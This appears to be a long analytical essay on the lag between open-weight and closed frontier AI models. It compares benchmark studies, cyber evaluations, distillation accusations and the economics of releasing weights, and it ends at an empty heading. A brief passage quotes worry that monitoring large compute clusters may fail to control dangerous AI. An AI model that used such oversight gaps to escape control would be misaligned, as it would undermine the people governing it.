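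Choosing a model for a company is much like running an unseen test, because no developer has trained on that company's files. *How far behind are open models?* speculates that the lag on real tasks is even longer than on private benchmarks. Large closed developers probably have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, and even private benchmarks favour tasks that a program can check. This is a reasonable guess, but the study has no data on real tasks. A longer lag also seems more likely on unusual tasks than on routine ones, because every developer trains on plenty of ordinary emails and summaries.

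### Why the longer figures may be too long

A tester who sends private questions to DeepSeek's own service reveals them to DeepSeek. Careful testers therefore use outside hosts that promise not to keep any data, but those hosts sometimes run open models badly, and a small set-up error can lower scores without anyone noticing. Closed models don't have this problem, since their own developers usually serve them, so private tests overstate the lag.

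Bad hosting can't fully explain the longer lag. CAISI ran the downloaded weights of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on servers it rented, used the developers' recommended settings, and checked some of its results against the developers' published scores. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it also used a prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. It still found lags of eight months for V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2.

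Some private tests are also less private for closed developers than for open ones. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. ARC's testers send their puzzles to closed developers' servers, but they test open models through outside hosts. If this exposure has raised closed models' scores, those models crossed some thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the measured lag is too long. CAISI also tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services, but it describes PortBench as uncontaminated.

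Luck also biases the measured lag. The first model to cross a threshold has often scored above its true ability by chance, and a benchmark that tests more closed models than open ones gives the closed side more chances to cross early. *How far behind are open models?* acknowledges this "winner's curse" but does not correct for it.

Private test results also go out of date when nobody runs the newest open models. A reader of the study pointed out that METR had last evaluated a Chinese model, Kimi K2, in November 2025, and asked how including CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 score of 46% for V4 Pro would change the results. One of the study's writers agreed that it would probably add a lag of about five months behind the closed models of November 2025, along with an older gap of eight or nine months. The study leaves the score out because CAISI ran the test under different conditions. The writer had expected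 V4 Pro to shorten the lag by more than it did, and said that scores like CAISI's could affect the results. The range of 8 to 10 months may therefore be somewhat too long for the open models of spring 2026.

Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a split over CAISI's evaluation on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Some users objected to the choice of held-out benchmarks and pointed to a popular thread that called the agency's work on DeepSeek a "hit piece". Others posted results in which V4 Pro solved advanced academic problems as well as frontier models did, for far less money.

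The critics have a point about PortBench, because outsiders can't inspect a secret test, and CAISI had published only a short description of it. CAISI is also a US government agency, so it isn't neutral in a contest between American and Chinese companies. But V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by nearly as much on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from an independent foundation, and Epoch's index gives almost the same lag.

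The cost comparison is easier to criticize. CAISI looked for an American model that was about as good as V4 Pro on public benchmarks and not much more expensive per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) later compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, a large closed model of similar ability on short security tasks. On the tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. Both comparisons are legitimate, and a buyer's saving depends on which closed model they would otherwise have used. But CAISI's method excluded the expensive closed models, which are the ones an open model undercuts most.

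### Closed models that nobody can buy yet

Every lag so far is measured from the day a closed model went on sale, but its developer had the model earlier. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They assume that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, about 114 days before the company released Fable.

If an open model matches a closed one four months after the closed model's release, and the closed model had spent nearly four months in testing, then the closed developer reached that level almost eight months before the open model came out. The open model also spent some time in testing, so the gap between the developers is the public lag plus the closed model's testing time minus the open model's. Cloutier and colleagues give no figure for open developers' testing time. They argue that long testing times at closed developers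 are nothing new, so a shorter public lag in 2026 does not simply result from American companies testing for longer.

Buyers can ignore the months before a closed model is released, since they can't use it for paid work yet. Those months matter to a government that wants to know how long it has before a dangerous ability becomes downloadable. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected security teams. CAISI later tested it on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of advanced hacking skill, with Anthropic's outer safeguards switched off to measure its full ability. Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. GLM-5.2, the best open model, was therefore 20 points behind GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, and 36 points behind the restricted Mythos Preview.

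### The lag on cyber tasks

Hacking is the ability with the most independent estimates of the lag. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the lag at 4 to 7 months. The institute had measured 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The range comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. A data analyst could do the easiest, while the hardest need more than ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro performed like Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

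The other kind is a simulated attack on a whole network. The main example, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on this test is therefore longer than the headline range.

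If this pattern holds outside security, open models will become capable of short tasks sooner than long projects. UK AISI is cautious about the pattern because it has fewer test networks than short tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either the security skill or the ability to sustain a long job. The institute also thinks its set-up slightly underrates open models, since it did not tune anything for them.

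Other estimates of the cyber lag fall within the same range. CAISI's July assessment also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on cyber, a lag of four months. Lyptus Research, which measures hacking ability by the length of task a model can complete, found a lag of about 5.7 months (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) applied Epoch's index to cyber benchmarks alone and found a lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3.

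It is unclear from these figures whether open models are further behind on cyber than in general. CAISI puts GLM-5.2 four months behind on cyber and six months behind overall. Epoch's cyber lag is longer than its general lag, which is four months under a lenient rule and six under a stricter one.

Kimi K3 is a clearer case of a model that does worse on cyber than its general scores suggest. At release it was three to five months behind the closed frontier, depending on the general index. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but far below the closed frontier. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. At the benchmark's highest level, K3 succeeded on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models succeeded on 20 on average. In "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step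 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, the best of them in seven out of ten attempts.

The two institutes did not give K3's lag in months. Their overall cyber score for it rests on ExploitBench alone, and results on that benchmark vary somewhat. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint assessment, up from 21% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) may explain why K3 is so much weaker here.

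In August, GLM-5.3 again showed a contrast between one published test and a broader measurement. Z.ai (Zhipu) announced that the model had scored 84.5% on the public security benchmark CyberGym. According to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), that was slightly above the 83.8% scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5, so GLM-5.3 did not trail on this test. But SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) noted that it did less well than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks.

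In later tests by outsiders, GLM-5.3 led the open models but trailed the closed frontier. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in a 17 September assessment quoted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, but trailed the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

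Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in late September that models like Mythos Preview had "now arrived", five months after its announcement. They claim that GLM-5.3, from Anthropic's competitor Z.ai, can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but not that it does the work equally well. Epoch's estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag is better because it is based on scores across several benchmarks rather than a competitor's judgement.

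## How the lag has changed since 2023 and whether it can be forecast

Before 2025, many estimates put the lag at a year or more. The best known came from Epoch AI's *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (November 2024), which compared benchmark scores and training compute for hundreds of notable models released since 2018. (The WeirdML team later gave its own study the same title.) Ben Cottier, who led Epoch's work, told TIME that the best open model matched closed models from about a year earlier. The lag varied widely by task, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open models, gives Epoch's range as 5 to 22 months.

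One of the examples was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, which matched the first version of GPT-4 after about 16 months. Yet Raschka puts the same model only 71 days behind at its release. Epoch measured forward from GPT-4 to the open model that matched it, while Raschka counts back from Llama 3.1, and 71 days earlier was 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. Closed models had not improved much in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, because OpenAI was mostly making GPT-4 cheaper and faster, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Llama 3.1 therefore had to be only slightly better than GPT-4 for Raschka's method to give a lag of just over two months instead of 16.

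### Three periods of catching up

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis think the lag should not be tracked over several years with one set of benchmarks, because each set eventually stops being useful. They instead divide the years since 2022 into three periods. In each, a closed developer takes the lead with a new kind of model, and the others then work out how to build something similar.

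SemiAnalysis chose a few typical benchmarks for each period, set the best result on each benchmark to 100, and averaged each model's relative scores. The averages can therefore be compared within a period but not between periods.

| Period | First closed model | Open model that caught up | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | about 17 months |
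| Reasoning | o1-preview (September 2024) | updated DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 4.8 months |

In the first period, the benchmarks were multiple-choice questions, word problems and short programs. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, and Meta's Llama 2, the first open model to come near the frontier, scored 39.9. Llama 3.1 405B later passed GPT-3.5 Turbo with 86. The second period began with a smaller gap. The original DeepSeek R1 was 12.1 points behind in January 2025, and the updated version closed the gap with a score of 78. For the third period, SemiAnalysis used tests of software engineering, web research and office work, and Kimi K2.6 scored 56.3 on them.

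The time taken roughly halves from each period to the next. But three periods give only two halvings, and each of the three numbers depends on a choice:

- Epoch AI's October 2025 study counted DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, as level with GPT-4. GPT-4 was stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so open models had presumably passed GPT-3.5 Turbo by then too. That would cut the first figure to 14 months or less.
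- On several benchmarks in the WeirdML team's study, the original R1 had already matched o1-preview after 4.3 months. On WeirdML itself, no open model had matched o1 after eleven.
- GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and beat Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests. The firm still starts the third period with Opus 4.5, which users found more reliable. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, with a score of 72.4.

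If the successive lags were 14, 8.5 and 6 months, the lag still fell, but more slowly, and if they were 14, 4.3 and 6 months, it fell and then rose. The lag was clearly longest in the first period whichever figures are used, but the data don't establish that it halves regularly.

Closed developers also sped up. SemiAnalysis calculates that they released a frontier model every 213 days on average in the first period, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 releases. So open models caught up in fewer months in each successive period, but closed developers released about as many models in that time. Releases differ in how much they improve, so this is only a rough measure of progress, but it suggests that a shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in capability.

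An open model that catches up with the first closed model of a period can still trail the frontier. When the updated R1 passed o1-preview's level in May 2025, OpenAI had already been selling o3, a much stronger reasoning model, for six weeks.

### Evidence that the gap has grown since early 2025

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the gap nearly closed and then reopened. Its figures come from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The last column uses the standard chess formula to convert each rating gap into a chance of winning a vote, leaving out ties.

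| Date | Best open model | Points behind the best closed model | Chance that a voter prefers the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Vicuna-13B | 174 | 73% |
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 51% |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | GLM-5 | 49 | 57% |

The figure for February 2025 comes from the report's comparison of American and Chinese models, in which R1 trailed OpenAI's o1. Stanford HAI itself gives the gaps as percentages: 15.2% in 2023, 0.5% in August 2024 and 3.4% in March 2026. But the percentages mean little because an Arena rating has no natural zero.

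Voters were therefore close to indifferent in early 2025 and preferred the closed model slightly more often a year later. Epoch AI's scores show a similar change over a shorter period. In August 2025, GPT-5 led Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B by about 4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At the end of December, GPT-5.2 Pro led DeepSeek-V3.2 by almost 8 points.

Arena ratings are a poor guide to how well models do difficult work, though. Lambert's *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) says that models soon became about as good at chat as that kind of test could measure. Stanford HAI also cites 2025 research suggesting that developers can adapt their models to Arena, so a high rating may partly reflect that adaptation.

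Other tests showed a wide gap in the same winter that Arena showed almost none. Just before R1 came out, the best downloadable model on the science test GPQA Diamond was Microsoft's Phi-4. Epoch AI found that it trailed o1 by 20 percentage points on that test and by 29 points on a set of hard mathematics problems.

### Why the same years support both stories

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that the gap had narrowed since January 2025, while Stanford HAI's 2026 report concluded that it had widened during 2025. The starting date affects such comparisons because R1 came out on 20 January 2025. A few weeks before its release, o1 was far ahead on reasoning, but a few weeks after, open and closed models were nearly tied on Arena.

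The developer yaroslavvb found that the lag was falling, but measured it from a high point. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the lag peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. V3 matched Claude 3 Opus on that index, whose 2026 version consists of tests that were very hard for any 2024 model. On SemiAnalysis's older and easier tests, V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which was only seven months old. The choice of tests therefore affects how high the lag peaked and how steeply it fell.

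The two sides also measure different gaps. SemiAnalysis measures how many months open models take to catch up, while Stanford HAI measures the difference in points on a given day. An open developer might copy a new kind of closed model in four months instead of eight, while the closed developer improves its own model twice as much in those four months as it used to in eight. The catch-up time would then halve even though the gap in points had doubled.

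Lambert adds that the industry shifts its focus to a new kind of task every 12 to 18 months, so a shorter lag can mean that open models have got better at last year's tasks just as closed developers turn to the next ones. He thinks the next ones are specialised jobs in fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where there are few good tests so far.

### An extrapolation that came due

In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the lag on the Intelligence Index. The lag had been falling since about the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026, which led Dborin to joke that civilisation had six months left.

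The same post gave a reason not to extrapolate the downward trend. When Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months for the whole period. Coding accounted for much of the original downward trend, with a lag that fell from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag grew moderately. The coding lag had little further to fall, so it could not have kept lowering the overall estimate at the same rate.

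By Raschka's count, which uses the Progress Index, the best open model was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. Lambert (2026) says in *Podcast #21* that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored in the low 40s on a new version of the index Dborin had used, 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Amazon released a new open model, Ergo, that week, but it was about six months behind.

The line's forecast of zero lag was wrong, but Dborin's flat average of about five months was only a little closer to the actual three months. On 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag was 64 days, which is closer to zero than to five months. The comparison is also loose, because the average covers 18 separate tests and the Progress Index combines many into one score. A single day's figure can't show whether the lag is flat or slowly falling, but it does rule out the idea that open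 models were about to draw level in 2026.

### The same lag can mean a larger gap

A constant lag in months keeps the capability gap constant only if the frontier advances at a steady rate. The frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, so a six-month lag would amount to about 7 points. If the frontier rose by 28 points a year, the same lag would amount to 14 points.

The difference between a 7-point gap and a 14-point gap on Epoch's scale would be easy to notice on some tests. If an open model scores 50% on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark with a slope of 0.21 on that scale, then by Epoch's formula a closed model 7 points better would score about 81%, and one 14 points better about 95%. If the frontier moved twice as fast, open developers would have to cut their lag from six months to three to keep the gap at 7 points.

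When models improve faster, the same lag in months also means a larger gap in the length of tasks they can complete. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's measurements and put the lag at 4.4 months. The task length that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models could. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% success rate on tasks of about 12 hours, which corresponds to about 7 hours for an open model. If closed models doubled their task length every 2.75 months instead, the same lag would mean a ratio of 2^(4.4/2.75), or about 3, and the open model's task length would be about 4 hours.

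Progress does seem to have sped up. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The figure used in the calculation above is therefore realistic for at least one company.

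METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, also from November, reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The faster fall is another sign that a month of lag may soon cover more progress than it used to. It doesn't imply that the gap will grow sevenfold, because nobody knows how to convert loss into ECI points.

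The published ECI scores do not yet show a growing gap between open and closed models. The gap averaged 8 points from January to May 2026 and 8.5 points from then until 1 September. This could be because open developers sped up too, or because the faster progress had not yet reached the models on sale.

For a task with a clear threshold, such as checking invoices against contracts, only the lag matters. A growing gap also matters to a buyer who competes with users of the best model, or who would pay for longer and harder tasks as soon as a model could do them.

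### Forecasts of convergence and of a widening lead

Forecasting the lag requires predicting the progress of both open and closed developers. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Epoch AI expected the gap to close rapidly after 2024, and TIME suggested that Meta's next model, Llama 4, could shrink it if Meta released the weights. Meta did release them, but Llama 4 fell short of expectations, and the gap shrank because of DeepSeek instead.

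Mozilla's trends also point to convergence. It estimated that the task length of open models was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends had continued from September 2026, open models would have made up the 1.74-fold difference in about eleven months, around August 2027. But this forecast is very sensitive to how fast closed models improve. If their task length doubled every 2.75 months while open models kept to 3.9, the difference would grow. If the halving that SemiAnalysis found continued, the catch-up time would also fall, to about two and a half months in the next period, though Cloutier and colleagues think the outlook for closed developers is better than the trend suggests.

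Nathan Lambert, by contrast, wrote for Interconnects in March 2026 that the gap was "more likely to grow than shrink", mainly because closed developers were moving into specialised work that is hard to learn from the public web. He saw only a small chance that open models would overtake closed ones, which would take either a scientific breakthrough that stayed hidden from the leading labs or an end to progress at the frontier. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, he still expected American closed labs to "clearly draw ahead".

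He does not expect them to get out of reach, however. In a June essay for Interconnects, he called it "overblown" to claim that AI systems improving themselves would give closed developers an unassailable advantage. He also admits that the record so far has surprised him, because he had expected closed developers' far greater computing power for training and research to widen their lead, especially from the second half of 2025.

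The general indices have not supported Lambert's view so far. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Lambert could reply that these indices leave out the specialised work he has in mind. Unseen tests give that reply some support because they show a longer lag than the indices do, but they don't show that the lag is growing. CAISI's estimate even fell from eight months to six, though CAISI used a different set of tests each time.

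The lag has shown no clear trend, so the best forecast for 2027 is that it will stay within the range of the past two years, from about two months after a strong open release to eight or nine months on harder tests or after a long wait for the next release. Funding problems could change that sooner than technical developments. Lambert expected Chinese open developers to have trouble raising money as soon as late 2026, with the effect on their models appearing three to nine months later. If so, the first sign of a lasting slowdown would come between early 2027 and that autumn.

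## How open models catch up, and whether developers will keep releasing them

Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have stayed within months of companies that have far more computing power, without seeing those companies' weights or training code. Premise 1 assumes that open developers can keep this up and will keep releasing their models. But a developer might catch up with the frontier and then keep its model closed.

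### Why following costs less than leading

A developer at the frontier pays for many experiments that fail. If it tries twenty ways of making a model reason better, at $5 million each, and one works, it has spent $100 million. A rival that finds out which one worked can repeat it for $5 million, plus the cost of filling in the details. Even learning only that some method works helps a rival, because it then knows that its search can succeed. OpenAI showed its competitors that such a method existed when it released o1-preview, and DeepSeek released R1 within months.

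Some methods are public. Anyone, including Moonshot's closed competitors, can read its 47-page report on Kimi K3. Closed developers publish less. When METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential findings from speeding up its competitors. Engineers who change employers take some of this knowledge with them. Such moves can also weaken an open developer. Alibaba's Qwen team had lost key people by the spring of 2026, and Interconnects thought this put the future of the leading family of small open models in doubt.

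Followers can also buy the material that models practise on. A practice environment might contain a copy of an online shop, an instruction to refund a customer's second order but not the first, and a program that checks the shop's records afterwards. Building one takes skilled work, but copying it costs almost nothing, so a supplier can recover its costs from the first buyer and still profit from selling to later ones at a fraction of the price. According to Lambert, a few leading American labs pay enormous sums for new environments and datasets, and the labs that follow them, often Chinese, buy the same things later at a steep discount.

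Finally, the same result takes less computation as methods improve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability. Developers measure the computation in a training run by counting operations, which are single multiplications or additions. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips would take a little under four months to perform 10^26 operations. If better algorithms halve the operations needed within six months, a developer six months behind could get the same result on the same chips in about two months. But it would have to know those algorithms, and Anthropic does not publish its own.

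### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the answers of a stronger one, the "teacher". Suppose an open developer wants its model to write better database queries. Its engineers collect 50,000 requests, such as "list every invoice that a customer has paid twice", and send them to a closed model through its ordinary paid service. They run each query the model returns on a test database and throw away the ones that give wrong results. They then train their own model on the remaining requests and queries.

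During training, the student reads a request and the beginning of the teacher's answer, then predicts the next token. If it gives probability p to the token the teacher wrote, its error on that token is −ln p, which is 2.3 when p is 10% and 0.22 when p is 80%. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total error over all the answers. After enough examples, the student also writes better queries for requests the teacher never received.

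The teacher's answers are cheap. If each of the 50,000 answers is 1,000 tokens long, the developer buys 50 million output tokens. At the $20 per million that Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5, those tokens cost $1,000.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents about training models on the answers of US ones. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer said the practice appeals to teams short of computing power because they can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it repeatedly.

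The method works less well for agents. A model's answer to a single question was a complete training example, but an agent's actions make sense only together with the files, tools and error messages it was working with. Interconnects argues that the most valuable parts are now the practice environments and the prompts that set the agent to work in them, and that closed developers can hide these much more easily than answers. A follower can still copy how Claude fixes a bug, but it needs its own supply of bugs and a way to check the fixes.

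### How much of the catch-up comes from distillation

American officials have suspected Chinese developers of distilling American models for years. Just Security traces the accusations to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data from OpenAI's service. The NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed official accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, in September 2026. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens in millions of requests since late 2024, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

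OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, and American developers block customers in some countries. The agencies allege that the Chinese companies got access through resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a seller blocked one. They say the companies also tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful than the final answer for training another model.

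The amount of distilled text doesn't show how much distillation contributed. A billion output tokens cost $20,000 at the price of Opus 5.5. A few billion are a tiny share of the trillions that large models train on, but a small amount of well-chosen data can make a big difference late in training, when a developer teaches the model to reason or use tools. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the distilled data.

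Some release dates also limit how much distillation can explain. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it could have helped only with later versions. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 about five weeks before Moonshot launched K3, and the US government had withdrawn it for part of that time. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to refine a nearly finished model, but it could hardly have used them to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch.

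Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations from the US State Department earlier in the year, TechRadar reported.

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it just one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since blaming distillation supports tighter US restrictions, while citing other factors gives Chinese engineers more credit. Lambert, who works for neither government, calls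 the focus on distillation a blind spot because people who focus on it overlook how much current training depends on practice environments.

The dates and Lambert's argument suggest that distillation is one factor among several. It probably shortens the last stage of training by weeks or months, and it saves open developers from having experts write thousands of example answers. Without it, the lag would probably be longer, but open developers could still use published methods, discounted training environments and the skills of their own engineers.

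The American agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious accounts, share information with each other, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could damage a distiller's training data, but they could also damage the work of an honest customer whom the developer wrongly flagged.

### Abilities that closed models refuse to show

A training dataset built from Claude's answers would contain few good examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block requests for help with it. The Decoder suggests that this may be why Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to the closed frontier on general tests, was so far behind it on writing exploits. The British and American institutes that ran those tests had switched off the American models' filters, so they measured skills that Moonshot could not have obtained by buying the models' answers.

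This explanation fits K3 but can't account for all open models. GLM-5.3 is the strongest of them at hacking, and its developer, Z.ai, is also on the agencies' list and would have met the same refusals. Z.ai must have found another way, and an obvious one is to build practice environments for hacking from old versions of public software. These contain known flaws, and a program can check whether an attack on them succeeds, so the developer doesn't need a teacher model.

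Refusals offer even less protection for the abilities used in ordinary paid work. A company can hide its model's hacking skills and still sell the model to accountants, but it can't sell accounting help without showing customers how the model does accounting, and competitors can buy the same help. A closed developer could keep an ability to itself by using the model only internally, but then it would earn nothing from customers for that ability.

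### What favours the leader

Kaplan's figures seem to suggest that a frontier model doesn't need an extraordinary amount of computation, which would help followers. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that this means plans to control AI by monitoring the largest computing clusters may fail, because developers with smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" Claude models, and would still be true if the strongest, Fable and Mythos, had taken more than 10^26 operations.

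The figures also leave out the experiments that come before a successful training run. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of why:

speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

The labour can be human or AI. If AI tools quadruple a lab's effective labour but its computing power stays the same, progress becomes only 4^0.55 = 2.1 times as fast, because researchers with too few chips have to wait to find out which of their ideas work. If computing power also quadruples, progress becomes four times as fast.

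By the same formula, a follower with as much labour as the leader but a tenth of the computing power would progress at 0.1^0.45 = 0.35 times the leader's speed. It would make about four months' worth of progress in a year, so its lag would grow by about eight months. The lag of open models has not grown that fast. Either the difference in computing power is smaller than tenfold, or followers get a large part of their progress from the leaders' discoveries, which the formula ignores. The second explanation is probably at least partly true. If so, open developers would find it hard to overtake the leaders, because copying helps less as they approach the model they are copying.

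The US government is trying to widen the gap in computing power. On 16 November it announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne. Enforcement is uncertain, as White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of having access to NVIDIA's GB300 chips despite the export controls.

Leading developers also use AI to speed up their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of progress, but METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving faster, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli thinks the share is below 50% after accounting for the computing power Anthropic added at the same time. If that is right, more of the leader's advantage comes from chips,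 which a follower can't copy.

A closed developer can also use a model for research before releasing it, and competitors can't distil the model during that time. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

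Developers behind the frontier also have AI assistants, though weaker ones. Moonshot reported that its Kimi K3 model wrote a compiler, which translates code for graphics chips, and that it matched or beat a widely used compiler on the tests it supports. In another demonstration, K3 designed a small chip in 48 hours without human help. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noted that Moonshot did not claim to have used any of this work to train its models, but he thought it suggested that future models might help with training.

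Customer data may be harder to copy than any method. When a programmer rejects a model's suggestion and types a correction, the company that runs the service can learn from both, if its terms allow it. A developer whose users download the weights doesn't get this data from them. Moonshot and Z.ai also sell popular subscriptions for programmers, so they collect some of it. But they have less access to American law firms and hospitals, where Interconnects expects large gaps to appear. Code was easier for models to learn because so much of it is public.

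### Why companies give weights away

Training a leading model is expensive, and a company that publishes the weights lets its competitors sell the result. Interconnects concludes that very few businesses have a real monetary reason to publish them. NVIDIA is the clearest exception because it sells AI hardware. If a customer has $1 million to spend on AI and the model is free, more of that money can go to hardware. Economists call models and hardware complements because people use them together, and a seller of one gains when the other gets cheaper. Google gave away the Android operating system and the Chrome browser for a similar reason, since both bring people to its search engine.

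Amazon rents out computers, so a free model such as Ergo could bring it customers in the same way. Meta's case is harder to explain. According to the analyst Nick Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open three days after releasing the closed Muse Wonder, and makes no money directly from either. Meta has no cloud business through which to sell Wonder, and Patience expects Spark Open to be good enough for many of the customers Wonder needs.

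Start-ups have other reasons to release open models. One good release can make an unknown company famous among programmers without a sales force or an advertising budget, as R1 did for DeepSeek. That fame helps the company raise money and hire. It can also earn some money by hosting its own model, because most people would rather pay for a cheap service than run a huge model themselves. Open weights also help Chinese developers reach foreign companies that would never send their files to a server in China but can run a Chinese model on their own machines.

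### Why they stop

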